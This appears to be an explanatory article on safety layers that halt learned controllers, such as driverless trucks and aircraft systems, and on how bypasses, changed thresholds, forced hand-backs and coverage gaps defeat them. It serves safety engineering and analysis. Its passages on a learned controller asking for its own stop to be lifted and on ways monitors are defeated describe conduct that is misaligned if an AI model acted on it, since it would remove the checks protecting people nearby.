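# Overriding stop conditions in learned controllers with partial safety layers

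## What does it mean to override a stop condition?

Many machines now take their commands from a **learned controller**, whose behaviour comes from training on data or reward, so nobody can fully check it by inspection. Examples include a neural network that steers a vehicle and a language model that operates software. Engineers usually add simpler devices that halt the machine when certain things go wrong, and the people who work with the machine sometimes want the halt lifted. An **override** is any act that keeps a stop condition from taking effect or ends its effect early. People use the word for several different acts, ranging from those that remove a protection altogether to those that remove nothing.

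### A truck in a warehouse

An imaginary driverless truck carries pallets around a warehouse. A neural network receives camera images and sets the speed and steering. Engineers have added a collision monitor, which reads a laser scanner at ankle height and brakes the truck when something enters a three-metre zone ahead; a speed limiter, which caps whatever speed the network commands; and a red emergency-stop button on the chassis. ISO's *Industrial trucks* (2023), the international standard for driverless trucks, uses "virtual bumper" for a non-contact detector whose signal can stop the truck or change its path or speed. It uses "protective stop" for a stop that a protective device initiates, whereas a person must trigger an emergency stop by hand.

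A person standing in the scanner's zone is a **stop condition**, a defined condition under which the system must halt or move to its safe state. A press of the red button is a **stop request**, an instruction to halt from a person or another system, and it counts whether or not the truck has detected anything. The **safe state** is the state the system should reach and hold in response to either. For the truck, that usually means standing still with the brakes on, but standing still or losing power is not safe for every system. For example, a crane that lifts with an electromagnet drops its load when the power goes. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) includes a safe hover and operation at restricted speed among its examples of fallback behaviour.

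Each of the truck's three devices is a **safety layer**, a component outside the learned controller that can block, change or replace its commands. The **monitor** is the part of a layer that decides whether a stop condition holds. In the truck, it consists of the scanner and a short program that checks the scanner's readings against fixed limits. When the monitor trips, a **backup controller** takes over the wheels. It is simple and trusted, and its job is to reach or hold the safe state. The truck's backup controller only brakes. This works only if the handover happens early enough, and a switching rule decides when it happens. Suppose the brakes need two metres to stop the truck. If a person is three metres ahead, the truck is in a **recoverable state**, meaning that the backup controller can still avoid the hazard. If the person is one metre ahead, the state is not recoverable, and braking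 can only reduce the force of the collision.

All three devices have gaps. The scanner misses a beam that sticks out at head height, the limiter doesn't protect someone who is already too close, and the button works only if someone is within reach. Each is a **partial safety layer**, meaning it covers only some hazards, or covers them only under stated assumptions. These assumptions also make the layers depend on each other, since a three-metre zone is long enough only while the limiter holds the speed down and the brakes are in good order. Control Engineering's *Ensuring AGV safety with standards compliance*, a trade article on automated guided vehicles, therefore treats collision risk as a matter for personnel detection, speed control and braking control together.

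### Why nobody can clear the network in advance

An engineer can read the speed limiter's program and work out what it will do at any speed. They can't read the network this way, because its behaviour depends on many numbers adjusted during training, and no single number represents the rule "stop for people". Test drives help, but they cover only the scenes that someone thought to stage. Zheng and colleagues add that a model's strong benchmark results do not establish that the whole system behaves correctly, or that it fails safely when conditions shift.

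The obvious alternative is formal verification, which means proving that a neural network's output stays within stated bounds for every input in a stated set. The field holds a yearly contest, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compares the scalability and speed of current tools. The methods work for networks of modest size. According to *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025), they generally do not scale much beyond that, and realistic sensors are difficult to model, especially when exposed to disturbances from their surroundings.

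Using a camera adds another problem, which faster computers would not solve. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) notes that safety properties are hard to define in terms of images. "No person within two metres" is a clear statement about a warehouse, but it is very hard to express in terms of pixel values.

Research on emergency braking gives some idea of how hard it would be to verify the controller of a truck like the one above. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) reports that Cai and colleagues built a camera-based braking benchmark in 2025 and tried to verify it, but left 38% of the greyscale version unresolved and the colour version unverified. Their method could not determine whether the unresolved portion was safe or unsafe, and later methods may well do better. But the controllers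 change too, and *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) puts the historical lag between a new control method and the techniques for verifying it at years to decades.

So engineers leave the network unproven and instead try to prove the safety of a small layer that can override its commands. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* describes this layer as a filter between the main controller and the machine, which lets one team design for safety and another for performance. In *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) explain that if the safety argument applies to the filter, engineers can retrain or replace the network without repeating the argument. This requires, among other things, that the network can reach the motors only through the filter, and that the filter's decision does not depend on new claims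 from the network about its own proposal. They call this the no-bypass assumption.

The arrangement is much older than neural networks. An interlock keeps a machine from running unless some condition holds, typically that a guard is shut. The European Union's Machinery Regulation (EUR-Lex, 2026), which applies from January 2027, requires the interlock on a movable guard to prevent dangerous functions from starting until the guard is closed and to give a stop command when it is no longer closed. An emergency stop is a control that a person operates to avert danger, and the Regulation requires it to back up other safeguards, not replace them. Chemical plants use a safety instrumented system, which brings the plant to a safe state when a measurement leaves its limits. Its sensors, logic unit and final elements, such as valves, are all separate from the equipment that runs the process. The truck's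 collision layer has the same three kinds of parts, in its case a scanner, a program and brakes.

### Five acts under one word

The terminology is inconsistent. The Petro Solutions' *Functional Safety Glossary* gives a single definition for bypass, override, defeat, disable, force, inhibit and muting. Automation Forum's *IEC 61511 Safety Bypass and Override*, named after the process industry's standard for safety instrumented systems, separates two of them: a bypass prevents the logic from acting, although the input may still be visible, and an override forces a signal or device to a fixed value. It adds that both remove the automatic protection and carry similar risks. Control theorists sometimes use "override" in the opposite direction, as *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) does when it describes a verified backup controller that overrides unsafe actions.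 It is more useful to sort these acts by what each one leaves in force.

Suppose a strip of packaging film hangs from a rack into the aisle, and the truck has stopped in front of it. There are at least five ways to get the truck moving again, and a warehouse worker might call any of them "overriding the stop".

*Bypassing the safety function.* An engineer disables the collision monitor for half an hour. This is a **bypass**, an override that temporarily disables a safety function. The truck will now drive through the film, and it would also drive into a person behind it. The limiter and the red button still work, but neither detects people. *Temporary Instrumentation and Controls Bypass* (2021), from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), lists other names for a bypass, including "impairing" and, where someone bridges a device's circuit, "jumpering". Kenexis, a safety consultancy,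 holds that every bypass needs a time limit and a **compensating measure**, a temporary protection that replaces what the bypass removes. For the truck, that could be a colleague who walks ahead of it with a hand-held stop control.

*Changing the threshold.* The monitor might ignore objects narrower than five centimetres so that the truck doesn't stop for dust and loose string. If someone raises the threshold to twenty, the monitor will also ignore the film and a human leg. This kind of override is easy to miss because the function still runs, still stops the truck for pallets and walls, and would appear healthy on a status display. The new threshold also doesn't expire automatically. The Machinery Regulation requires the manufacturer to establish the limits of safety functions as part of its risk assessment. It forbids changes to settings or rules that could lead to a hazardous situation,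 whether operators or the machine itself make them, including while the machine is learning.

An operator can also override the stop by switching the truck to a maintenance mode, if it has one, in which the scanner is inactive by design. The protections that remain depend on what the designers built into that mode. When a machine has to run with a protective device disabled, the Regulation sets four conditions for the mode selector. It must lock out all other modes, permit dangerous movement only while somebody keeps a control pressed, permit it only in conditions of reduced risk, and prevent anyone from triggering a dangerous function by disturbing a sensor. If a design cannot meet all four at once, the selector must activate other protective measures. A well-built mode therefore adds other protections when it disables one, which an improvised bypass does not do.

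*Resetting the stop.* A worker pulls the film down, checks the aisle and presses a reset button. A **reset** is a deliberate act that clears a stop after its cause has gone. Every safety function stays active, and the truck will stop again if anything enters the zone. Strictly speaking this is no override, because the stop has already done its work. Pressing the same button while the cause is still present is one, and the button cannot always tell the difference. The Regulation's own wording blurs the line, since it speaks of an emergency stop that holds until someone has "specifically overridden" it. Its rule is nonetheless clear: releasing the device may only permit a restart and must never cause one. (The Regulation exempts the travelling function of mobile machinery from its section on stopping, so for the truck's own wheels this is a model to copy and not a legal duty.)

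*Replacing the controller's command.* Finally, a person can steer the truck around the film with a joystick while the collision monitor stays active. This overrules the network but not the stop condition, so the truck still brakes if they steer towards a colleague. This too falls outside the strict definition of an override, although it may be what a driver first thinks of on hearing the word. The Regulation requires this arrangement for autonomous mobile machinery, whose control system must perform the safety functions itself even when a remote supervisor gives the orders.

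A **permissive** is a condition that must hold before the system accepts an override, for example that the truck is at a standstill and an engineer's key is in the panel. In process plants, the word more often refers to a condition for starting equipment. A stop condition is **non-bypassable** if no request made during operation can disable it.

### Why anyone would want one

Some overrides are legitimate. A pump that trips on low flow could never start without one, because there is no flow until the pump runs, and AIChE lists this bypass among its start-up examples. Technicians also need to trip sensors to test them without halting the plant each time. A faulty sensor can keep a working machine stopped. Stopping can also create a danger, as when a truck halts across an escape route during a fire.

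### Who asks, and what they can see

The local operator stands in the aisle and can see hazards that no sensor on the truck covers, such as a beam at head height or a colleague about to step out from behind a rack, but can't see the system's internal state. A stopped truck looks much the same whether its scanner has detected a foot or has a dirty lens, and there may be no visible sign that someone bypassed another safety layer an hour ago.

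A maintenance engineer, by contrast, has the panel open and the logs on a laptop, and so can tell a failed scanner from a real obstacle and list which functions are active. But the engineer may not be able to see the aisle, and can't see the traffic that will pass through it later while the bypass is still in place.

A remote assistant sees only what the truck's cameras and messages deliver, with some delay, so glare that misleads the network also appears on the assistant's screen. Under the Regulation, a remote supervisor of autonomous mobile machinery may only stop it, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. The supervisor may give these orders only while they can see the working area, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices are operational. The supervisor therefore may not bypass a protective device remotely.

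The learned controller can also request an override. The truck's network might output a signal that the path is clear, and a language model that operates software can write a message asking to continue. Such a controller has the fullest access to its own inputs and to the task it was pursuing when the stop came, but it has no independent way to check those inputs. If the network has misclassified a person as a strip of film, its request to proceed is based on the same error, and a safety layer that took the request as evidence would no longer be independent of the component it exists to check.

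## How does a safety layer stop a learned controller, and what does an override break?

A safety layer that uses no evidence from the network can still check the network's next command against the machine's physics. The standard way to do this is the **Simplex architecture**, in which the learned controller runs the machine until one of its commands would put the machine in an unrecoverable state, and a backup controller then takes over. Sha and colleagues devised it for control software in general, and Phan, Grosu and colleagues adapted it to neural networks in *Neural Simplex Architecture*.

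### Switching over and handing back

Many times a second, the learned controller proposes a command and the safety layer checks it before it reaches the motors. The layer's monitor predicts the state the command would produce by the next decision. If the backup controller could still avoid the hazard from that state, the monitor lets the command through. If not, the monitor discards the command and the backup controller takes over from the present state, which is still recoverable.

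Let x be the current state (say, position and speed), u the proposed command, k(x) the backup controller's command and F(x, u) the predicted next state. R is the **recoverable region**, the set of all recoverable states. Ravaioli, Dunlap and Hobbs (2022), in *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation*, give the switching rule in essentially this form:

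send u if F(x, u) is in R; otherwise send k(x).

R must contain no state in which the harm has already happened, and if the backup controller drives from any state in R, the machine must still be in R at the next decision. At each decision, the safety layer passes the learned controller's command only if it leads to a state in R. Otherwise the backup controller drives, which also leads to a state in R. So if the machine starts in R, it never leaves R and never reaches the harm. This holds for any command the network might produce, including a random one.

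Phan and colleagues list three ways to make the prediction. The monitor can simulate the machine for one step, or compute every state the machine could reach within one step, which allows for uncertainty. It can also skip the prediction: engineers shrink R by the most that a single step could change the state, and the backup controller takes over whenever the machine leaves the smaller region, whatever the command. (Black-Box Simplex, a later variant, checks whole sequences of commands while the machine runs.)

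In the traditional design, the backup controller keeps control permanently once it has taken over. This is safe, but it leaves a warehouse truck parked in the aisle until somebody comes. Phan and colleagues therefore add a rule for handing control back to the network, which they call reverse switching. Control may return only in a state where no command from the network would trigger an immediate switch back to the backup controller. They propose two versions of the rule. One simulates the network and the machine several steps ahead and returns control if no switch would occur in that time. The other returns control once the machine is a set distance inside the boundary. Both are stricter than simply reversing the rule for switching to the backup, because otherwise a machine hovering at the boundary would switch rapidly back and forth between the two controllers.

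In some designs, a person decides when to return control to the learned controller. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* calls a safety layer "latched" if it keeps intervening until a separate release condition is met, and gives the example of a human operator who returns control after assessing the problem. The reset button on the warehouse truck works this way.

### A braking example

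A vehicle drives towards an obstacle at speed v. It can accelerate at up to a and brake at up to b, and the monitor decides every T seconds. The backup controller brakes as hard as it can, which stops the vehicle in v²/(2b) metres, so a state is recoverable if the gap to the obstacle is larger than that.

The monitor has to allow for the worst command, which is full acceleration until the next decision. In that time the vehicle covers vT + aT²/2 metres and its speed rises to v + aT. Only then can it start to brake. The command therefore passes only if

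gap > vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2b).

With v = 6 m/s, a = 2 m/s², b = 3 m/s² and T = 0.1 s, the three terms are 0.6, 0.01 and 6.41 metres, which add up to about 7.02 metres.

Now suppose the gap is 6.8 metres. The vehicle can still stop in 6 metres, so the monitor hands over to the backup controller and the vehicle stops with 0.8 metres to spare. The stop looks needless to someone watching, but an override that let the network accelerate for one more step would cause a collision. A tenth of a second later, the gap would be 6.19 metres and the speed 6.2 m/s, and the vehicle would need 6.41 metres to stop. Even if the backup controller braked at full force from then on, the vehicle would hit the obstacle at about 1.1 m/s, a slow walking pace.

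The example also suggests why operators come to distrust such layers. A layer that works properly always intervenes while there is still room to stop, so operators can easily believe afterwards that it could have waited.

### Which overrides break the guarantee

Steering by joystick, as in the warehouse, leaves the argument intact, since the monitor checks a person's command just as it checks the network's.

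Military aircraft already use this kind of safety layer, with a human in place of the learned controller. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* describes how a student F-16 pilot passed out in May 2016 during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system could do this without detecting that the pilot was unconscious, because it intervenes when it predicts that the path of its own recovery manoeuvre is about to meet the terrain.

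Overriding the monitor, by contrast, breaks the safety argument, which holds only if the check runs at every step. In the braking example, one missing check was enough to cause a collision.

A changed threshold can do more damage than a skipped check, because it stays in force. Suppose a technician, tired of early stops, sets the monitor's braking figure to 4 m/s² when the brakes deliver only 3. The required gap falls from 7.02 to about 5.4 metres. If the network then accelerates for one step from just above the new threshold, the vehicle hits the obstacle at 3.1 m/s, even with full braking afterwards. Worn brakes or a wet floor would have the same effect without any override, since R is accurate only if the braking figure used to calculate it is accurate.

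Forcing a hand-back can be unsafe, even though Phan and colleagues write that the choice of hand-back rule does not affect safety. Their claim is true of any rule that meets their requirement, but an operator who forces a hand-back bypasses the rule. In their switching logic, the network's first command after a hand-back goes to the motors unchecked, because the rule has already established that no switch would be necessary. Forcing the hand-back at 6.8 metres therefore gives the network the one unchecked step in the example. Designers could close this gap by having the monitor check that first command too. A forced hand-back would then be harmless apart from the flicker, and the vehicle would keep braking.

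### Changing the command as little as possible

Switching can change the command more than safety requires. At 6.8 metres, the network outputs somewhat too much acceleration, and the vehicle brakes fully. If the monitor checked the actual command instead of the worst possible one, it could allow coasting, which needs a gap of only 6.6 metres for one step, or even an acceleration of up to 0.97 m/s². A minimal-change safety filter works on this principle, replacing each unsafe command with the closest safe one.

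A filter that checks only one step ahead would let the vehicle run right up to the boundary of R and then have to brake at full force. To avoid this, Ravaioli and colleagues use a **control barrier function**, a function h that measures how much safety margin is left. It is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. For the vehicle, h can be the gap minus the braking distance, which is 0.8 metres in the example. The filter accepts a command only if

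(rate of change of h) + α(h) ≥ 0,

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. In plain terms, the margin may shrink, but the less of it remains, the more slowly it must shrink, and once it is gone it may not shrink any further. At each step the filter solves a small optimisation problem to find the command closest to the proposed one that satisfies the inequality.

The choice of h matters. If h were simply the gap, its rate of change at any instant would be −v whatever the command, so the inequality would put no limit on the acceleration. With the braking distance included, and α(h) set to a constant c times h, the inequality becomes

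acceleration ≤ b(ch/v − 1).

At 6 m/s and with c = 1 per second, the filter starts to reduce a requested acceleration of 2 m/s² when the obstacle is 16 metres away, and the vehicle slows gently. With c = 10, it does nothing until the gap is 7 metres and then acts abruptly. At 6.8 metres it would still allow 1 m/s². The constant is therefore a threshold like any other, and raising it to avoid early slowdowns reduces the safety margin. The inequality also assumes that the filter corrects the command continuously. If a computer held the 1 m/s² allowed at 6.8 metres for a tenth of a second, the vehicle would end up about 7 millimetres outside the recoverable region, so a real filter needs an allowance for its update rate.

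Papers disagree about whether barrier-function filters prevent "chatter", abrupt changes in the command that wear out actuators and annoy passengers. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, switching can cause chatter, and barrier-function filters eliminate it but require more computation. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, list chatter as a weakness of the filters themselves, because small fluctuations near the boundary can turn the constraint on and off repeatedly. Both can be right if the first claim is about a filter with clean measurements and the second is about one with noisy sensors. Jäger and colleagues' other objection seems harder to answer. For some machines, the optimisation problem is difficult to solve within a guaranteed time, and a filter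 that gets no solution has no safe command to send. Switching needs only a yes-or-no check and a backup command that is always available.

### Blending a pilot's commands with automatic ones

A third kind of layer mixes the two commands. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a system called Guardrails that sends

(1 − λ) × (pilot's command) + λ × (backup command),

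where λ = e^(−βh) for as long as some margin h is left. Far from any limit λ is close to zero and the pilot flies freely. At the edge of the safe region λ is one, and the backup controller has full control. The constant β sets how early the automatic command makes itself felt. In the braking example, with β = 1 per metre, λ is about 0.45 at a gap of 6.8 metres, and a request for full acceleration comes out as light braking at about 0.25 m/s².

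Guardrails computes h by simulating its backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, from the aircraft's present state and taking the smallest margin during the turn. The simulation treats the aircraft as a point mass.

The system flew on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16, in September 2024. At each of fourteen test points over five flights, the pilot had instructions to push against a limit. In one test, the aircraft stayed between a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet, and λ never reached 1, so the pilot always kept some control. In another, the pilot tried for about 25 seconds to roll the aircraft into forbidden airspace. Guardrails held λ close to 1 throughout and kept the aircraft parallel to the boundary.

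Singletary and colleagues count all fourteen test points as successes, which is fair for the altitude and airspace limits but slightly generous for the g-force limits. For those, Guardrails only capped the command at 4 g, and the measured force exceeded the cap by fractions of a g because the real actuators behave in a more complicated way than the model. When the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, the aircraft bobbed up and down as control passed rapidly between pilot and backup. Giving the backup more authority near the limit could have damped this, but Singletary and colleagues prioritized the pilot's authority. They also found that Guardrails intervened earlier than necessary near the floor.

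No learned controller flew in these tests, although the aircraft can carry one. A pilot deliberately trying to exceed the limits is a demanding test, but a network might produce rapid, erratic commands that no human would. The pilot could also disengage Guardrails, and did so to end one of the tests. This removes the protection completely, unlike pulling on the stick while Guardrails is active.

Jäger and colleagues are sceptical of blending in general, because a mixture of two sensible commands may not be sensible. If the operator steers left around a pillar and the backup controller steers right, the average goes straight ahead. Guardrails avoids this at the edge of the safe region by using only the backup command there. But the mixed behaviour before that point is harder to analyse than a clean switch, and a designer who wants a proof may have to start blending in the backup controller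 earlier than the situation requires.

### Fewer needless stops

A layer that intervenes too often gives people a reason to switch it off. While Auto GCAS was in development, one pilot remarked that a single false "fly-up", an automatic pull-up with no ground to avoid, would probably lead pilots to disable the system. Its designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above "prevent collisions". To find out what counts as interference, researchers in a 1995 study had pilots dive towards the ground and start a recovery when they felt they had to. From the results, the designers decided that an automatic recovery counts as nuisance-free if it begins less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which it would still clear the ground. Pilots can choose a "min" mode for low flying, which has smaller buffers and gives less protection. This is a threshold change, but the designers worked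 it out in advance.

A safety layer can avoid needless stops by ordering a milder action first. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a taxiing system in which a neural network estimates the position of the runway centreline from camera images to guide the steering. Conventional software estimates the aircraft's position from satellite navigation, classical image processing or inertial sensors, depending on which is most reliable at the time. If the aircraft is drifting off the centreline, the layer can order "slow" before "halt". Slowing shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates. In the braking example, halving the speed to 3 m/s reduces the required gap from 7.02 to about 2.02 metres, so a vehicle that slows early can often keep moving where a faster one would have to stop.

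The taxiing system also has a monitor that checks whether the current camera images resemble the network's training data. The safety layer uses the result to help decide whether to lift a temporary slow or halt order. Collins Aerospace built the demonstration on Boeing's Deep Taxi platform. To provoke failures, the engineers used badly trained networks, including one that had seen only morning images and had to steer at four in the afternoon. The layer intervened and kept the aircraft safe. Cofer doesn't report how many full stops the "slow" order prevented.

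The other way is to enlarge the recoverable region, so that the layer switches later. Jäger and colleagues did this for a delivery robot that must stay within one metre of a planned path. How far the robot can stray and still recover depends on how sharply the path bends. A single fixed region has to allow for the sharpest bend anywhere, so it is small. They instead computed a separate region in advance for each range of curvature. While the robot drives, the monitor applies only the regions for bends the robot could meet during a recovery. They also gave the robot a slower and a faster backup controller, and a command passes if either could recover from the result.

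They first ran 1,000 simulations for each configuration, using the same equations as in the safety proof. In every run, a fault reversed the driving controller's steering for three seconds. The robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres from the path, even though the layer predicted only one step ahead. With both backup controllers available, the robot was on average 0.44 metres off the path when the layer switched, a modest gain over the 0.41 and 0.39 metres with each backup controller alone. These runs compared one backup controller with two, so the benefit of the curvature-dependent regions rests on the mathematical argument that they contain the fixed region.

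One-step prediction was not enough outside the idealised simulation. The robot strayed by up to 3.3 metres in a more realistic simulator with wheel slip and sensor noise, and the physical robot strayed by up to 11.4 metres. A ten-step prediction, covering half a second, was enough in the simulator but failed three times on the physical robot. All three failures occurred with the pair of backup controllers, which was meant to let the layer switch later. Only a fifteen-step prediction kept the robot within its one-metre limit in every configuration. It switched so early that the robot never strayed more than 0.69 metres, which turned much of the extra room back into safety margin.

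Finally, Jäger and colleagues put the layer around a neural network that had learned to drive from recordings of a human operator. In three runs on an urban test track, the robot stayed within 0.42 metres of the path, and the layer intervened on average once per run, for about a second at most. They excluded interventions at the start and end of the track, which they attributed to breaks in the planned path. They used a twelve-step prediction, which they had not tried in the fault tests. No serious fault occurred in the three runs, so they provide little evidence of whether twelve steps would have been enough to handle one.

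## What happens when the safety layers cover only some hazards?

A safety layer can be partial in four ways: engineers did not specify the hazard, no sensor can detect it, the layer's model of the machine or its surroundings is wrong, or two constraints apply at once and no command satisfies both. In any of these cases, the switching rule may not prevent harm.

### Four gaps in coverage

A specification that was complete at installation can become incomplete when the surroundings change. In *Ontology-Compiled Control Barrier Functions for Heterogeneous Robot Teams*, Wu, Ghoreishi and colleagues (2026) simulated a warehouse in which robots work among people who ignore them. One safety filter had constraints only for the three kinds of robot in the original design. When the team included unfamiliar kinds, such as a forklift or a heavier drone, safety violations occurred in 89–100% of episodes.

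Their remedy is to write safety rules for general categories and have software derive the specific ones. If a rule sets a minimum distance between airborne robots and people, it automatically applies to any new model that engineers register as a drone. This filter still failed in 20–70% of episodes, depending on the scenario, and every failure followed a conflict between constraints. The method also needs someone to state the hazard as a rule. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, 2025) describes a hazard that is difficult to state this way, in which a robot arm might spill the contents of a bag.

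A clear rule doesn't help if the sensors can't measure what the rule is about. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) had a robot arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate. The safety filter had to lift the pan before the wax got hotter than 72 °C. In 20 trials, a filter using only a colour camera failed 85% of the time, while one that also used an infrared camera always succeeded. An ordinary accuracy score would have hidden the problem. A classifier using the colour images correctly labelled 87% of moments as safe or unsafe, but largely because most were safe. When both labels counted equally, its score fell to 63%.

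Sometimes a camera can detect harm but doesn't provide the information needed to predict it. In a second task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that might contain rice. The camera could detect a spill, but not whether the bottle was full. The colour-only model rated a spill as unlikely for more than half of the movements that then caused one. With a touch sensor on the finger, this error occurred once.

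In the simulated warehouse, the filter's model is wrong for the heavier drone. This drone brakes less strongly than the ordinary ones, so a filter that uses their braking figure overestimates how quickly the heavier drone can stop. Wu and colleagues prove that the filter can then show a positive safety margin in a state from which no command will keep the drone out of a forbidden zone. A technician who enters 4 m/s² for brakes that deliver 3 makes the same error, but here it arises without anyone changing a threshold, because the figure was right until the fleet changed.

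Learned models add another difficulty because nobody may know where they are wrong. *Latent Safety Filters* (2026) warns that a filter can certify a learned summary of the sensor data as safe while the physical state is unsafe. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) says that a filter with an imperfect learned model may even make a situation worse, and recommends that the robot halt and ask for a human when the filter can no longer keep its uncertainty below a set limit.

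Constraints can conflict even when each one is correct. Suppose a truck must brake at 2.5 m/s² or more to avoid hitting a person ahead, but its load of glass will topple if it brakes at more than 2 m/s². Either constraint is easy to meet alone. Cohen, Lavretsky and Ames (2025), in *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems*, call constraints compatible in a given state if at least one command satisfies them all, and note that most published results on barrier functions cover only a single constraint. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (2026) points out that checking constraints one by one does not establish that they are compatible. Wu and colleagues prove that once three robots interact, there are states in which every pair has a positive safety margin but a collision is unavoidable.

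McQuinn, Hamilton and colleagues (2024), in *Run Time Assurance for Simultaneous Constraint Satisfaction During Spacecraft Attitude Maneuvering*, encountered this problem with a simulated satellite that has to point its antenna at a ground station during communication windows, avoid certain directions, stay cool and keep its solar panel charging the battery. When these demands conflict, the filter's optimisation problem may have no solution. They therefore gave the low-priority constraints slack variables with a very high penalty, so the filter violates those constraints only when it has no alternative. At least one constraint must have no slack variable. In effect, the designers decide in advance which stop condition gives way, which is better than leaving the choice to someone on the spot.

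### What a shield guarantees when it cannot see everything

Some safety layers can give a guarantee even though their sensors reveal only part of the state. The best-developed examples come from reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error from a reward signal. A **shield** is a safety layer that blocks any action that could lead to a violation of a formal safety requirement, both during and after training. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) describes shields that keep a list of every state the system might be in. After each action, the shield replaces the list with every state that could follow, then removes those that don't fit the latest sensor reading. It permits an action only if, whatever the next reading is, the controller would still have a way to avoid the forbidden states.

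For example, a truck might stand on a row of numbered floor cells, with a drop at cell 7. The command "forward" moves it one or two cells, and "wait" leaves it where it is. The truck is in either cell 2 or cell 3. The shield permits "forward", because afterwards the truck can only be in cell 3, 4 or 5, where it can still wait. A second "forward" could take it from cell 5 to the drop, so the shield blocks it. But if a painted line crosses cell 5 and the floor sensor reports no line, the truck must be in cell 3 or 4. A second "forward" would then take it no further than cell 6, so the shield permits it.

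The shield needs to know which transitions are possible, but not how probable they are. The system is guaranteed never to enter a forbidden state if the model includes every transition that can really occur. One sentence in the paper states this condition backwards, but the formal definition is clear. Extra transitions in the model only make the shield more cautious, but a missing one can let the system enter a forbidden state. For example, if the truck can slide three cells on a wet floor and the model omits this, the shield may allow a move that takes the truck from cell 4 over the edge. The sensor model must also be right, since a floor sensor that misses the painted line would cause the shield to rule out the truck's true position.

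A shield that only has to avoid forbidden states may block every action and leave the truck parked. Carr and colleagues therefore also consider shields that keep the agent out of dead ends, so that it can still reach a goal. For these, the model must contain exactly the real transitions, because an invented one could make an unreachable goal look reachable. The agent must also keep trying every permitted action, and the guarantee puts no limit on how long it takes to reach the goal.

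After training, they gradually switched the shield off and found that the agents stayed safe. This supports a modest kind of override, but only empirically, because the theorem doesn't apply once the shield is off. They suggest doing this when entering a forbidden state would be unfortunate but not safety-critical.

To compute a shield, software has to consider the different lists of states the system might be in, and the number of lists can grow exponentially with the number of states in the environment. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) splits the environment into parts, computes a shield for each and connects them. This works in environments about a hundred times larger than earlier methods could handle, but the guarantee still depends on how complete the model is.

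Other shields accept some risk. In Pranger and Könighofer (2026), *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, the user sets a limit, for example a 5% chance of reaching an unsafe state within 15 steps, and the shield blocks actions that exceed it. If every action exceeds the limit, the shield permits the least risky ones. The shield calculates the risk of each action separately, as if the agent will act as safely as possible afterwards, so an agent that takes a permitted 4% risk at each of 15 steps has a 46% chance of an accident. The shield also uses a simplified model that keeps only the features relevant to safety, so the model omits any hazard that the modeller considered irrelevant.

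### Safe driving, failed mission

A warehouse truck could keep a safe distance from every person and still drive into a chemical store that it must never enter. Its collision layer would not stop it. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, tested this kind of failure in a driving simulator. They gave faulty high-level commands that led vehicles to skip required checkpoints, enter restricted areas or use up the budget they needed to finish. They tested each method on the same 108 runs.

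With no safety layer, 44% of the missions succeeded. Three layers that checked only driving safety, including a Simplex design, achieved between 40% and 48%, which is within the margin of error. They detected none of the mission faults because they had no information about the mission. A monitor that compared the current state with the mission rules detected some faults, but success stayed at 44% because the monitor often intervened too late. A monitor that predicted several steps ahead and checked both driving safety and the mission raised success to 73%.

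The pattern was similar when a neural network trained for highway driving supplied the commands. It completed 28% of 36 runs alone, 25% with a driving-safety layer and 75% with the mission monitor.

Driving-safety failures still occurred after the mission check was added. Of the 30 failed runs that Tsai and Hariri analysed, 24 included one. In all 30, the fallback controller had taken over but could not save the mission. The controller follows the lane and slows down, which reduces the risk of a collision but can't undo a missed checkpoint.

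### The arithmetic of layers

Engineers add layers in the hope that one will catch what another misses. The benefit is easy to calculate if the layers cover the same hazards and fail independently. A demand is an occasion on which a safety layer has to act to prevent an accident. Suppose a machine faces 0.1 dangerous demands a year, or one every ten years. One layer fails on 1 demand in 100, the other on 1 in 10. (The weaker layer is at the edge of what HSE's *Management of instrumented systems providing safety functions of low / undefined safety integrity*, guidance from the British safety regulator, calls low integrity, a risk reduction of a factor of ten or less.) An accident requires both to fail:

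0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0001 accidents a year, or one in 10,000 years.

Now suppose that neither layer covers 20% of the demands. Each of those leads to an accident:

0.1 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.01 × 0.1 ≈ 0.02 accidents a year, or one in 50 years.

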